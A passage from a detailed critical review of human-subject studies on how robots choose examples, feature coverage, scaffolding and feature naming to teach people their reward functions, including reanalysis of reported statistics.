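People still learn something from a robot that doesn't choose its examples, because they see whatever it happens to do. To measure this, the researchers recruited 33 more people, of whom they kept 28, and showed them the car in eight random environments. The best of the chosen sequences scored higher than the random one, but not significantly (p = 0.23). The single example chosen for the exact observer seems to have taught people less than the random sequence.

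To avoid an unusually lucky or unlucky random sequence, the researchers drew 1,000, ranked them by how much each would teach an exact observer, and used the middle one. But in their simulations, an exact observer learned the true weights completely from the random sequence. If that was the same sequence, at least half of the 1,000 must have tied for first place, so the ranking could not show whether the chosen one was typical for people.

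Longer sequences did not in themselves help participants. The correlation between the number of examples in a sequence and participants' scores was 0.03, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

### What people learned from one-sided examples

Participants did well on a test if they had already seen the car use the correct strategy for it. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither. Participants who had seen the car cut in but never merge behind tended to expect it to cut in every time.

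Huang and colleagues turned this pattern into a count of helpful examples for each strategy. If a sequence contains any examples of the strategy, the count is the number of those examples. Otherwise, it is minus the number of examples of the opposite strategy.

| Strategy in the test | Examples of it | Examples of its opposite | Helpful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge in front | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Merge behind | 0 | 3 | −3 |
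| Stay behind | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change lanes to avoid a tailgater | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed up ahead of a tailgater | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The count correlated with participants' scores at 0.83, which is very high for data of this kind. Each data point was one group's average score on one test. The reported p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ is consistent with 42 points, which would be seven groups taking six tests each.

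The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems of how much a sequence teaches overall. Suppose that participants who saw only merges in front always choose a merge in front, pick between the two versions at random, and report a confidence of 6. They average 0 on the test where cutting in is right and −6 on the test where merging behind is right. Participants who saw no merges and guess with the same confidence average −3 on each test. Each group's total is −6, even though the helpful-example count predicts the first group's scores very well. The researchers also devised the count after noticing the pattern in the same data, so some of the fit comes from hindsight.

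### Adding the missing strategies

Covering both strategies of a pair should remove the bias, so Huang and colleagues added a coverage term to what the algorithm maximises:

P(true weights | examples) + ν × (number of strategies shown at least once)

The first part is the observer's belief in the true weights. The number ν starts at 0, so the algorithm begins with the same examples as before. It becomes 1 when the next example would raise the belief by less than a small threshold. After that, an example of a new strategy adds 1 to the total. Since a belief can't change by more than 1, the algorithm chooses such an example over any example of a strategy already shown. If several examples show new strategies, the algorithm chooses the one from which the assumed observer would learn most.

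In an earlier workshop abstract, *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, Huang, Held and colleagues had already proposed combining a noise-tolerant observer with coverage of the robot's strategies.

For the follow-up, the researchers recruited 63 people and kept 53. One group saw the sequence chosen for the best noise-tolerant observer, with examples added until it covered the eight strategies. The other saw one random environment from each strategy. The researchers compared both groups with the two groups from the earlier experiments that had seen the same kinds of sequence without coverage.

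| Comparison | Reported p |
|---|---|
| Best observer model against exact observer | 0.025 |
| Best observer model against random examples | 0.23 |
| Coverage alone against random examples | 0.159 |
| Coverage plus best observer model against random examples | 0.049 |
| Both groups with coverage against both without | 0.07 |
| Coverage alone against exact observer | none |
| Coverage plus best observer model against the same model without coverage | none |

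The group that saw examples chosen with both coverage and the observer model had the highest average of the four, and it was the only one that significantly outperformed the group that saw random examples. Huang and colleagues conclude that both are useful. They also say the combination outperforms methods designed for exact observers, but the only test they report against the exact observer used the version without coverage.

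No reported test compared coverage alone with the exact observer's single example. Coverage alone probably did better, since it scored above random examples and the single example seems to have scored below them. But the difference between coverage alone and random examples was not significant, and the groups were recruited in different rounds.

### Problems with the follow-up

The p-value of 0.07 for coverage does not match the statistic printed beside it, F(1,107) = 1.82, which gives a p-value of about 0.18. Huang repeats both numbers in her dissertation two years later. The 1.82 may be a t statistic. For a comparison between two levels, F is the square of t, so F would be 3.31 and p would be 0.07. In that case, coverage had a weak effect that narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05. If 1.82 is the correct F value, the data show little sign of any effect.

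The comparison of distance measures in the first experiment has a similar oddity. Its F statistic has 163 error degrees of freedom, which should be fewer than the number of participants. But only 161 people remained in all six groups together, and this analysis left out the exact observer's group. The researchers may have counted the strategy-distance group twice, because their design had a place for it under both noise-tolerant rules. Counting people twice makes the evidence look stronger than it is, and even so the p-value was 0.07.

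The p-values are not corrected for the number of comparisons. The researchers tested the best of five noise-tolerant models against the exact observer after seeing which one was best. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of candidates, which turns 0.025 into 0.125. They also compared three groups with the random one, so the same correction turns 0.049 into about 0.15. This is stricter than necessary because these comparisons share a group, but even a mild correction would raise 0.049 above 0.05. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their significant result for the combination does not account for multiple hypotheses.

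The follow-up also did not randomly assign people to coverage or no coverage. Both groups with coverage were recruited in the last round, and both groups without it were recruited in earlier rounds, so anything else that changed between rounds would look like an effect of coverage. About 15 or 16 per cent of participants failed the attention question in every round, which suggests the rounds were similar, but the only other checks available are age and gender.

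The argument that the observer model adds something to coverage is weaker still. It relies on one group beating random examples at p = 0.049 while the other failed to at p = 0.159, but two groups can fall on either side of a significance threshold and hardly differ. A direct comparison would have been the right test, and the researchers do not report one. They did test for an interaction between coverage and the observer model, and found none. With about 28 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly three quarters of a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from coverage or the observer model.

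The test favours coverage because each of its six situations tests a different strategy, and a sequence with full coverage contains an example of every one. A random sequence of eight environments contains on average fewer than three in which the car interacts with anyone, because two thirds of all environments are in the "other" class. Given what participants did with one-sided examples, it would be surprising if coverage had not helped at all on this test. The test included no situations outside the three classes, such as a junction or two other vehicles at once, so it does not show whether coverage helps with those.

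### Eight strategies and five features

Even with cleaner statistics, we could learn little about feature coverage from the study, because a sequence can show every strategy and still leave a feature's weight unclear. For example, acceleration and deviation from the initial speed both increase whenever the car speeds up or slows down. A participant who has watched the car merge in front, merge behind and speed up ahead of a tailgater knows something about how it treats changes of speed, but she may not know whether its reward penalises abrupt changes or being away from the initial speed.

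To tell these apart, she needs to see the car choose between two ways of slowing down. Suppose it has to be 10 metres per second slower after five seconds. It can brake evenly, losing 2 metres per second each second, or hold its speed for four seconds and lose all 10 in the last. Ignoring the gap to the other vehicle and the rescaling of the features, the totals are as follows.

| Way of slowing down | Squared acceleration, added up | Squared deviation from the initial speed, added up |
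|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 5 × 2² = 20 | 2² + 4² + 6² + 8² + 10² = 220 |
| At the last moment | 10² = 100 | 10² = 100 |

A car that weights both features equally brakes at the last moment, because the penalty for that is 200, compared with 240 for braking evenly. If acceleration counts twice as much, the penalties are 300 and 260, so the car brakes evenly. Both ways of braking can end in a merge behind the same van, so they belong to the same strategy. Once a sequence contains one merge behind, the coverage term does not increase for a second, even if the second would separate the two features.

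Huang suspects that her participants overlooked acceleration. If they did, strategy coverage would therefore not have helped them. Feature coverage also doesn't guarantee that a person sees every strategy. Someone who watches the car brake to stay behind a van can see that closeness matters, but if they have seen only this strategy, they may be surprised when the car cuts in.

### Remembering examples and inferring rewards

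Huang suggests that participants relied on memory as well as inferring the car's weights. When they met a new merge, they may have recalled the merges they had seen and expected the car to do something similar. If they had only inferred the weights and predicted the car's behaviour from them, it is not obvious why they would need to see each strategy. The generalized context model similarly assumes that people categorise a new object by comparing it with examples they remember.

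Her hybrid model calculates two predictions for each trajectory the car might take in a new environment. The first comes from reward inference, and averages what each candidate set of weights predicts, according to how strongly the observer believes in it. The second adds up the similarity of the trajectory to each remembered one:

Σ (similarity of the environments) × (similarity of the trajectories)

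The similarity of two environments is 1 if they are in the same class and 0 otherwise. The similarity of two trajectories is 0 if they follow different strategies, and otherwise depends on their average physical distance. As printed, the formula uses the distance itself, which would make a less similar trajectory more likely. Huang describes the opposite, so this is probably a mistake. The hybrid takes the smaller of the two predictions, so the observer expects a trajectory only if both memory and reasoning support it.

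An invented merge shows the effect of this. The last option is correct, and the second, third and fifth columns contain predictions that add up to 1 within each column.

| Option | Reward inference | Memory, after merges in front only | Hybrid | Memory, after both strategies | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In front, narrow gap | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.3 | 1/8 |
| In front, wide gap | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2/3 | 0.2 | 1/4 |
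| Behind, narrow gap | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1/4 |
| Behind, wide gap | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 3/8 |

After seeing only merges in front, the hybrid observer gives the right answer a probability of zero, although her reasoning about rewards favours it. Seeing one example of merging behind raises this to 3/8. If she has seen no merges, memory gives every option zero, so the formula makes no prediction. If she then guesses, she gives the right answer a probability of 1/4. The model therefore reproduces the order that Huang and colleagues found in people, who did best after seeing both strategies, worse after seeing neither, and worst after seeing only the wrong one.

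The best version of the hybrid correlated with participants' average ratings at 0.61, which accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Reward inference or memory alone reached at most 0.40, or 16 per cent, but the worst version of the hybrid is no better than memory alone. Part of this improvement is to be expected, because Huang designed the memory part after the coverage results, based its rule that an unseen strategy gets no support on those results, and tested it on the same participants. Huang and colleagues also present the hybrid in the journal version of the study, where they conclude that their original observer models do not fully capture how people extrapolate.

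One-sided examples can also mislead an observer with no such memory. The invented car from the start of the report has four candidate weights on closeness, −1, −2, −3 and −5. Suppose the true weight is −2. The car cuts in at the first merge, where braking would delay it by two seconds, and brakes at the second, where braking would delay it by 1.2. At first, an exact observer gives a probability of 3/4 that the car will brake at the second merge. After she watches it cut in at the first, only −1 and −2 remain, and that probability falls to 1/2. Her belief in the true weight has doubled, but her prediction for the second merge has got worse. Watching the car brake there would leave only −2. Each strategy limits the weight from one side, so even a person who only infers rewards often needs to see both.

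The extra examples in the follow-up could distinguish the two accounts. The algorithm added them only when the assumed observer had almost nothing left to learn about the weights, so if they still helped people, people were learning in some way that the observer model leaves out. That would be strong evidence for memory, or something like it, but it depends on the comparison between the observer model with and without coverage, and there is no reported test of that comparison. Huang also mentions other possible explanations. People may first predict which strategy the car will use and then which path it will take, or they may believe that the car has different objectives in different kinds of situation.

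A separate experiment with 147 people also provides evidence for memory. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) chose examples either for a learner who infers rewards or for one who copies what the system did in similar cases. In one task, a disguised simulation of HIV treatment, participants predicted the choice of drugs from bar charts of test results. The other task used a grid of coloured tiles. Participants predicted nine choices and then explained how they had made their predictions.

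In the treatment task, 78 per cent of people described comparing the new case with the examples, and only one person described anything like a goal. People predicted correctly 45 per cent of the time after seeing examples chosen for a copying learner, and 33 per cent after seeing examples chosen for a reward-inferring learner. Guessing would give 25 per cent. In the grid task, 27 per cent described inferring a goal, 15 per cent described copying, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. The two kinds of examples taught equally well in the grid, but people who described inferring a goal were right 66 per cent of the time, while those who described copying were right only 27 per cent of the time, barely above the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

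So people differ in how they learn, and the task matters. Lage and colleagues think participants copied more in the treatment task because they knew less about it. That would suggest more reward inference about a car, since most adults know a good deal about driving. But Lage's participants could see the examples while they answered, which makes comparison easy, whereas the driving study showed its examples one at a time. Huang's correlations don't show which method any one person used, because she averaged the ratings within each group. A group in which half the people remember and half infer could look like a group in which everyone does both.

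A few participants in the grid task made a different kind of mistake. They wrote that the system seemed to be heading for the centre of the screen, although their instructions said that only the tile colours mattered. Someone who believes this can remember every path they have seen and still predict the wrong one when the colours move.

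## Does introducing features a few at a time help people?

Teachers often start a difficult subject with a simplified version and add complications later, which educators call scaffolding. A delivery robot could do the same by first showing examples in which only mud and steps matter, then adding recharging stations. People who can follow only a few features at once should benefit most. Early examples with mud but no noise would also keep an observer from blaming the mud for a detour the robot took because of noise.

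Lee and colleagues have used "scaffolding" to mean two different things. In 2021 they ordered examples by how much each one narrows down the reward weights, so that people saw the least demanding first. In 2022 they also limited how many features the early examples involved. Much of the evidence on scaffolding comes from studies that changed only the order, and those studies cannot show whether people benefit from having fewer features to think about.

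### An easier start

Lee and his co-authors built on a method that Brown and Niekum designed for an ideal learner, who follows the exact rule. The method lists every constraint that the robot's possible examples place on the weights and removes those that follow from the others. It then treats choosing examples as a set-cover problem, selecting them greedily until they supply every remaining constraint. In the 2021 tasks, two or three examples were enough.

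The method favours examples that convey several things at once. In one version of the delivery task, the robot can leave without delivering the package if the job isn't worth the effort. Suppose it delivers the package in 10 actions, including a two-action detour round some mud. This trip shows that the delivery is worth at least 10 actions and that mud is at least as bad as two extra actions. An ideal learner takes in both facts together, but Lee and colleagues came to suspect that people find it hard to process information about several weights at the same time.

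Their first remedy was to show easier examples before the set-cover ones. They measured each example by how many of the possible weights it rules out, and assumed that an example that rules out few is easy to grasp. They sorted the 25,600 possible examples in the delivery task by this measure, divided them into six clusters, and drew examples of low, medium and high information from three of the clusters. The measure ignores the number of features, so an example that rules out half of the possible weights counts the same whether it involves one trade-off or all of them.

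Lee and colleagues (2022) tested whether introducing features a few at a time helps, using the same 108 people who took part in their comparison of similar and cluttered examples. Each person saw five examples in each of three small grid tasks and then predicted the robot's path on new maps. People who saw examples of increasing information got 89 per cent of the easy tests right, 69 per cent of the medium ones and 34 per cent of the hard ones. People who saw only high-information examples scored 85, 62 and 46 per cent. Only the difference on the hard tests was significant (p = 0.05), and it favoured the people who saw only high-information examples. A third group saw the easier examples in reverse order and did as well as the first group on the easy and medium tests. Lee and colleagues report that this form of scaffolding produced no significant learning gains.

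The comparison between increasing and decreasing order was weak because every sequence ended with the two or three set-cover examples, so the two groups seem to have differed only in the order of the first two or three examples. People who saw only high-information examples may have done better on hard tests by copying the examples, which those tests resemble.

The measure of information was also a poor guide to difficulty. *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) describes examples in which the robot gave up. Such an example usually places a single constraint on the weights and leaves half of the possible weights, so the method ranked it as easy. People in pilot tests found it hard to understand and predict. Lee suggests that people try to work out how the robot will do the job, and don't ask whether it will do it. He removed the option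 to give up from the later studies.

Some participants also missed the feature being taught, even though it was the only difference between the scenes. They could not replay earlier examples, and one wrote of seeing the same distance to the goal twice with different outcomes. If a new patch of mud causes the robot to take a detour but the person overlooks the mud, the robot seems inconsistent.

### Choosing examples that contradict expectations

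In 2022, Lee and colleagues began measuring how informative an example is by comparing it with what the person probably expects the robot to do.

1. The method keeps a set of all the weights that the person could still believe in, and draws a sample from it.
2. For every possible example, it works out the path that each sampled belief predicts and compares it with the robot's actual path. Each disagreement places a constraint on the weights.
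3. The example's score is the size of the set before the person sees it divided by the size afterwards.
4. The method shows the example with the highest score, shrinks the set, and starts again until no example would shrink it further.

In an invented example with one unknown weight, crossing mud is as bad as taking three steps, but the person thinks it could be as bad as taking anywhere from zero to ten steps.

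| Shortest way round the mud | What the robot does | Range she still believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 extra steps | Goes round | 2 to 10 | 10/8 = 1.25 |
| 4 extra steps | Drives through | 0 to 4 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| 8 extra steps | Drives through | 0 to 8 | 10/8 = 1.25 |

The method shows the middle example first, so she begins by watching the robot drive through mud, as it would if mud did not matter. The next example, the two-step detour, narrows the range to between 2 and 4 and is the first to show her that mud carries a penalty. She ends up with the right range, but someone teaching her in person would probably have started with the detour.

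To test the method, the researchers recruited 216 people and dropped four with very poor scores. The study used three grid tasks with three reward features each. One was the delivery task, one had two kinds of tile with different penalties, and one let the robot reduce the penalty for each step by picking up a skateboard or following a marked path. Participants watched five examples in each of the first two tasks and seven in the skateboard task, which they could replay, and then predicted the robot's path on six new maps per task.

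The researchers rated a test as hard if few of the weights a person might plausibly believe after seeing the examples would lead to the right answer. These ratings matched people's results well. People got 86 per cent of the easy tests right, 71 per cent of the medium ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones.

Half of the participants saw examples chosen to contradict their expectations. The other half saw examples chosen by the 2021 method, which compares the robot's path with versions of it that differ by one action. People who saw the surprising examples scored lower on easy tests (83 per cent against 90, p = 0.002) and higher on hard tests (44 per cent against 37, p = 0.048). Over all the tests, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. The group that saw the surprising examples also reported more mental effort, replayed the examples more often and took longer to answer.

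Nothing in this comparison changed which features people attended to. The new and old methods compare the robot's path with different alternatives, but both assume a person who considers every feature.

### Adding features gradually

The same experiment included the only direct test of adding features a few at a time. An observer can learn weights only relative to one another, so the smallest useful lesson has two features. In the delivery task, the method first removes every example that gives information about recharging, which leaves only the trade-off between mud and steps. This removal is called masking a feature. The method then masks mud instead, to teach the trade-off between recharging and steps, and finally allows examples that involve all three features. Steps are a good reference feature because they appear in most comparisons.

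Half of the people in each of the two groups described above saw examples in this order, which made four groups of 54 before exclusions.

| How the researchers chose examples | Features added gradually | Easy tests right | Hard tests right | All tests right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against one-action changes | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| Against one-action changes | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Against the person's expectations | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
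| Against the person's expectations | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Adding features gradually had no significant effect on scores (p = 0.18) or on mental effort (p = 0.14), and Lee and colleagues conclude that it made no difference. With about 106 people in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so a large overall benefit in these tasks is unlikely.

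The group scores suggest a more limited benefit. The fall on easy tests came entirely from people who saw surprising examples without a gradual introduction, who scored 75 per cent. Those who saw surprising examples with a gradual introduction scored 91 per cent, as high as any group, and the researchers found the difference significant. Without masking, the highest-scoring first example is likely to involve several weights at once, and masking prevents that. A gradual introduction may therefore help when the examples would otherwise be too much to take in, and add little when they are already simple. The researchers did not predict this pattern, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

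The four groups differed in what each example conveyed, but in theory they could all know the same things by the end. The 75 per cent group would have needed fewer examples in two of the three tasks, so the researchers gave it less informative ones there to keep the number of examples equal across groups. The group's low score therefore doesn't come from seeing fewer examples.

Masking also affects attention only indirectly. All the participants learned the full list of features before they saw any examples, and nobody told them to ignore recharging at first. A masked feature makes no difference when comparing the robot's path with the alternatives. A recharging station could even stay on the map if it was too far away to be worth visiting. Someone who considered all three features throughout would have learned the same things from the early examples as someone who considered two.

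The study's closest thing to a measure of attention is people's ratings of mental effort. Those who saw surprising examples with gradually added features gave the highest ratings, with a median of 3 out of 5 against 2 in each of the other groups. This is the opposite of what we would expect if seeing fewer features at a time made the task easier.

Lee and colleagues suggest that three features may be too few for a gradual introduction to matter. In 2021 they had cited research indicating that people can reason about around four variables together, and all their tasks have fewer features than that. The simulated car in the driving study had five features and would have been a better test. But a longer list could make people settle on the features they learn first and neglect the rest, as in the learning traps.

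### Testing people between lessons

The people who saw surprising examples did worse on the easy tests, so the researchers suspected that some lessons had moved on too quickly. Their 2024 study therefore tested people during the teaching. Lee and colleagues divided the delivery and skateboard tasks into lessons that each covered one trade-off or a few closely related ones, such as how mud compares with steps. One group only watched examples. A second group also took a test after each lesson and saw the right path if they failed. In a third group, people who failed also saw a new, uncluttered example of the trade-off they had missed, then took more tests until they answered correctly.

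The researchers measured regret, the difference in reward between the best path and the path a person predicted. It averaged 0.42 for the 68 people who only watched, 0.29 for those who also took tests, and 0.24 for those who also took tests and received extra examples. The 43 per cent drop from 0.42 to 0.24 was significant (p = 0.027). Most of it came from the skateboard task, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The groups had the same median number of examples and tests, so more practice alone does not explain the improvement.

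All three groups learned the trade-offs in the same gradual order, so the study cannot show whether that order helped. The extra examples came closest to directing attention to a particular trade-off, because the program chose each one to match the person's mistake. But the people who received them did not do significantly better than those who only took tests and saw the right answers. The groups also did not differ in their ratings of "focused attention", but those ratings come from a scale of how engaged people feel and do not show which features they were thinking about.

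In a further, exploratory study for his dissertation, Lee gave some people the robot's weights as numbers. They had higher regret than people who learned through examples, tests and corrections, whether or not those people also received the numbers. The gap was larger in the skateboard task. But people rated the numbers as easier to use.

People who can see every feature's weight can't be missing a feature or wrong about how much it counts. Their mistakes must come largely from working out the best route, which is hard when a skateboard is worth fetching only if it is close enough and the goal is far enough away. Some of the wrong answers in the other studies probably have the same cause, so a low score on a prediction test is weak evidence that someone overlooked a feature.

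### Showing people a common mistake

Narayan tried to correct particular misunderstandings by showing people wrong examples. Mathematics teachers sometimes ask pupils to explain what is wrong with a faulty solution, and some studies have found that this helps pupils remember the method. In Narayan's version, people saw a path the robot would not take, explained in writing what was wrong with it, and then gave the right path with their reasons.

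To find suitable mistakes, Narayan went through the wrong answers people gave in the 2024 study. If most wrong answers to a test were the same path, Narayan used that path as the example. Otherwise, Narayan looked for a false belief that could explain most of them. In one delivery test, the common mistakes all cut through the mud, as if crossing it were less than twice as bad as taking a step.

The lessons covered one trade-off at a time, and everyone took their tests on the same maps. The groups differed only in the form of the tests. The 14 people in the control group predicted the robot's path, another 13 predicted it and explained their reasoning, and the remaining 12 received the wrong paths. Everyone took a final test right after the lessons, and 30 people came back for another test 24 to 36 hours later.

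The groups did not differ significantly in how many paths they got right, either immediately (p = 0.53) or on the later test (p = 0.87). Between the two tests, the average number of right answers fell in the control group and rose in the other two groups. Narayan takes this as a sign that explaining and correcting mistakes helps people remember, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). Five of the 13 people who only explained their reasoning did not return, compared with two in each of the other groups. If the people who found the tasks hardest dropped out, the group's results would look better than they should. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

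The thesis also cites Lee and his co-authors for the claim that scaffolded lessons improve people's predictions, which their own results do not support.

A wrong path draws people's attention to one trade-off more directly than a correct example does, because they have to find the fault. But they aren't told that the fault concerns mud. People in the control group who made a mistake on a test also saw the right path next to their own. Anyone who made the most common mistake therefore saw the same contrast in either group, so the wrong paths added something new mainly for people who would have avoided that mistake anyway.

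Narayan collected 363 written explanations that could show what people attended to, but the thesis sorts them only by style of reasoning. A further analysis could count which features people mentioned and compare those who saw the wrong paths with those who only explained their own answers. This would show whether seeing a wrong path through the mud makes people think about mud more often.

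## Does naming the overlooked feature work better than showing it?

When a robot shows a person a wrong path through mud, she still has to work out that the mud is the problem. The robot could instead tell her that mud affects its reward and then show its examples. If her attention never changes on its own, she needs a prompt like this, because no choice of examples can teach her about a feature she does not notice.

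### What examples cannot teach

The prior-keeping observer of the delivery robot attends to mud and steps but not to noise. Take two of her candidates that agree on the mud penalty and differ on the noise penalty, such as (3, 1) and (3, 3). Both give the same probability to everything she takes from an example, so each example multiplies her belief in both by the same number. The ratio between them never changes:

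P(3, 1 | examples) / P(3, 3 | examples) = P(3, 1) / P(3, 3)

If she starts out thinking the two equally likely, she still does after a thousand examples, whichever ones the robot picks.

Well-chosen examples can still protect her from false conclusions. For instance, the robot can avoid showing a single detour round both mud and noise, because she would attribute it to the mud. People's attention also shifts, so a puzzling detour might make someone look at what she had been ignoring. There is little reason to rely on this, however, because people in the eye-tracking experiments looked for longer after a mistake but mostly at the same features.

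Words alone are not enough either. Suppose the true penalties are 3 for mud and 1 for noise, and the observer initially considers all four pairs equally likely.

| What the robot does | Her belief in the true pair |
|---|---|
| Tells her that noise matters, and shows nothing | 1/4 |
| Shows its route past both hazards, and says nothing | 1/2 |
| Tells her that noise matters, then shows the route | 1 |

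The message doesn't indicate how much noise matters, so both penalties remain possible. The order also matters, because if the robot mentions noise only after the example, she has to remember whether the route crossed the noisy area, which she had no reason to check at the time.

### Revealing features in order of teaching risk

In 2018, Haug and colleagues built an algorithm on this combination, using the teaching risk, which bounds how much reward a learner can lose through the features she does not see. The teacher knows the true weights and what the learner can see, and has a fixed list of features it could reveal. Each round has three steps.

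1. For every feature on the list, the teacher calculates what the teaching risk would be if the learner could see that feature as well.
2. It reveals the feature that would leave the lowest risk, and the learner adds this feature to her view.
3. The teacher demonstrates its behaviour, and the learner looks for behaviour that matches the teacher's totals on all the features she now sees.

Haug and colleagues explain that revealing a feature could mean making a person aware that some quantity is crucial, or installing another sensor on a self-driving car.

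Suppose a learner sees only the delivery robot's steps, so the teaching risk is 0.95. The teacher can reveal mud, noise, or the total number of hazards the robot crosses.

| Feature revealed first | Teaching risk afterwards |
|---|---|
| Mud | 0.30 |
| Total number of hazards | 0.43 |
| Noise | 0.90 |

The teacher reveals mud first. In the next round, revealing either remaining feature brings the risk to zero, because someone who knows the total and the mud can work out the noise. The total would have been a worse first choice, since it does not distinguish a route through mud from one through noise.

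If the teacher could reveal any combination of features, it would reveal the whole reward and finish in one round. Haug and colleagues rule this out by fixing in advance which features the teacher can reveal. They suggest that a human learner may need features that are simple combinations of things she can observe.

When every item on the list is a single reward feature, the algorithm reveals the missing feature with the largest weight. Its choices therefore depend on the units of the features, as the teaching risk does. For Huang's simulated car, it would reveal acceleration and turning last, although a passenger who ignores either one often expects the wrong trajectory. Helping people predict a robot's movements may require a different order.

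Haug and colleagues first tried the algorithm on a grid of 25 blocks, each with its own feature. A few blocks had large rewards or penalties, and the rest had almost none. Over 100 runs with learners who began with different random views, the algorithm usually first revealed one of the blocks with a large reward or penalty.

They then compared three ways of choosing what to reveal, on a grid with 100 features and a list of 70 that the teacher could reveal. Minimising the teaching risk gave clearly better results than revealing features at random. It did slightly worse than a method that simulated the learner's progress with each remaining feature and picked the best one. That method took far longer to run, though, and requires the teacher to know exactly how the learner learns.

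All three versions revealed features and then demonstrated, so the experiment does not compare revealing a feature with choosing better examples. The learners were algorithms that used each new feature immediately and kept using the old ones, whereas a person who hears that noise matters still has to notice it on every trip. Haug and colleagues mention teaching people only as a hope for later work.

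### Telling people what a robot has missed

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues tested whether people can spot a neglected feature by watching. When the robot infers that a person neglected a feature in their demonstrations, it asks for new ones.

The researchers asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm as it carried a mug across a table. They told everyone the four objectives, which were to keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from the laptop and away from people. The robot already had a fixed set of demonstrations that neglected one objective, and it asked for more demonstrations in three ways.

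- **Unguided:** it asked the participant to show it how to move the mug to the edge of the table.
- **After showing:** it first moved the mug in the way its current reward favoured, and said that this was how it thought it should do it.
- **After naming:** it said that it was uncertain how to handle one feature, such as the distance to the laptop, and asked the participant to focus on that.

Every participant went through all three, in varying order, with the distance to people neglected in one task and the distance to the laptop in the other. The robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether it could find that feature itself. After each set of three new demonstrations, the robot relearned its reward. The researchers then used the true reward to score the trajectories the robot now rated highest, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated the change in score.

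| How the robot asked | Change in reward | Workload (0 to 100) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| After showing | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| After naming | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the overlooked feature worked better than showing it or giving no guidance (p < 0.001), and showing it did no better than giving no guidance (p = 0.97). The differences in workload and preference were not significant.

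Nearly all the participants reported emphasising a feature after the robot named it, but they often reported emphasising the wrong one after watching the robot move. They had three advantages that a passenger in a self-driving car usually lacks. They knew all four features, they knew that the robot had misunderstood something, and the researchers had asked them to look for it.

However, participants saw only one movement before each request, and the robot had not chosen it to make the neglected feature stand out. An arm that passes the laptop at a moderate distance may look fine. The result suggests that people often miss a feature in an ordinary example, but showing might work better if the robot picked a scene where the feature clearly mattered.

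The gain in reward is harder to interpret. After naming a feature, the robot assumed that people had attended to it and largely ignored the others, and it set its sensitivity to each feature accordingly. After the other two requests, it treated all features alike. When the researchers dropped this assumption from the naming condition, the change in reward fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When they used the assumption in all three, naming still did slightly better, but no difference was significant (p ≥ 0.18).

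The demonstrations were hardly better, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the robot knowing what people were attending to. Merker and colleagues reasonably argue that only naming a feature justifies assuming that people are attending to it. A robot that teaches people could gain in a similar way. If it has just asked a passenger to watch its braking, it has better grounds for choosing examples she will learn from.

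Naming a feature did change how people demonstrated. When the robot named the distance to people, that distance varied far more between participants (a standard deviation of 0.099, compared with 0.022 without guidance and 0.031 after showing). A feature's name doesn't specify the right amount of it, and Merker and colleagues think some participants took the request to mean keeping a safe working distance, while others took it to mean staying as far away as they could.

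Participants also became less consistent about the features the robot had not named. When it named the distance to people, the distance to the laptop varied more than three times as much as it did without guidance. An observer might likewise stop watching for mud if the delivery robot tells her to watch for noise, and so learn less about mud. The robot could name a different feature before each viewing, so that she does not have to notice both hazards by chance.

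### Directing attention while people answer questions

Researchers were asking people about single features well before 2026. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), people compared two ways of driving and said which feature most influenced their preference. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), Peng, Sun and colleagues asked for preferences about features such as a mushroom's colour as well as about the whole mushroom.

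*Asking Smarter Questions*, the follow-up by Merker and colleagues, reverses the order and names the feature before the person answers. Another 12 people watched pairs of simulated movements with the mug and chose the one they preferred in each pair. The study varied whether the robot named the neglected feature first and whether it had corrected its starting belief about that feature. Everyone tried all four combinations, with ten questions for each of two neglected features.

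Naming the feature and correcting the starting belief each led the robot to a better reward (p < 0.001 for both). The two helped about equally when used alone and worked best together. Naming also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose clearer (p = 0.026). The average workload rating fell from about 25 to 17 out of 100, whereas it barely changed in the demonstration study. However, people did not rank the versions with naming significantly higher.

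These results differ from the researchers' own simulations. There, with the uncorrected starting belief, the robot learned a worse reward from simulated people who attended only to the neglected feature than from those who considered every feature. The simulated people could consider every feature without effort, whereas real people may answer more accurately when they have one thing to look for. A small pilot for *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* fits this explanation, since people's choices matched their estimated preferences more closely when the robot also asked about features. The pairs in that pilot also differed in fewer features, which may have made them easier to compare.

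As in the demonstration study, the robot assumed that people attended to the feature it had named. The reported comparisons do not separate the effect of this assumption from any improvement in people's answers.

In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of naming it peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers focused on that feature and gave no evidence about how to balance it against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction once the robot has learned enough about that feature, but they have not tested this.

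An observer who learns from a robot would face the same difficulty. After the delivery robot mentions noise, it should show her a choice between making noise and taking extra steps, and she has to pay attention to both.

### When people are the learners

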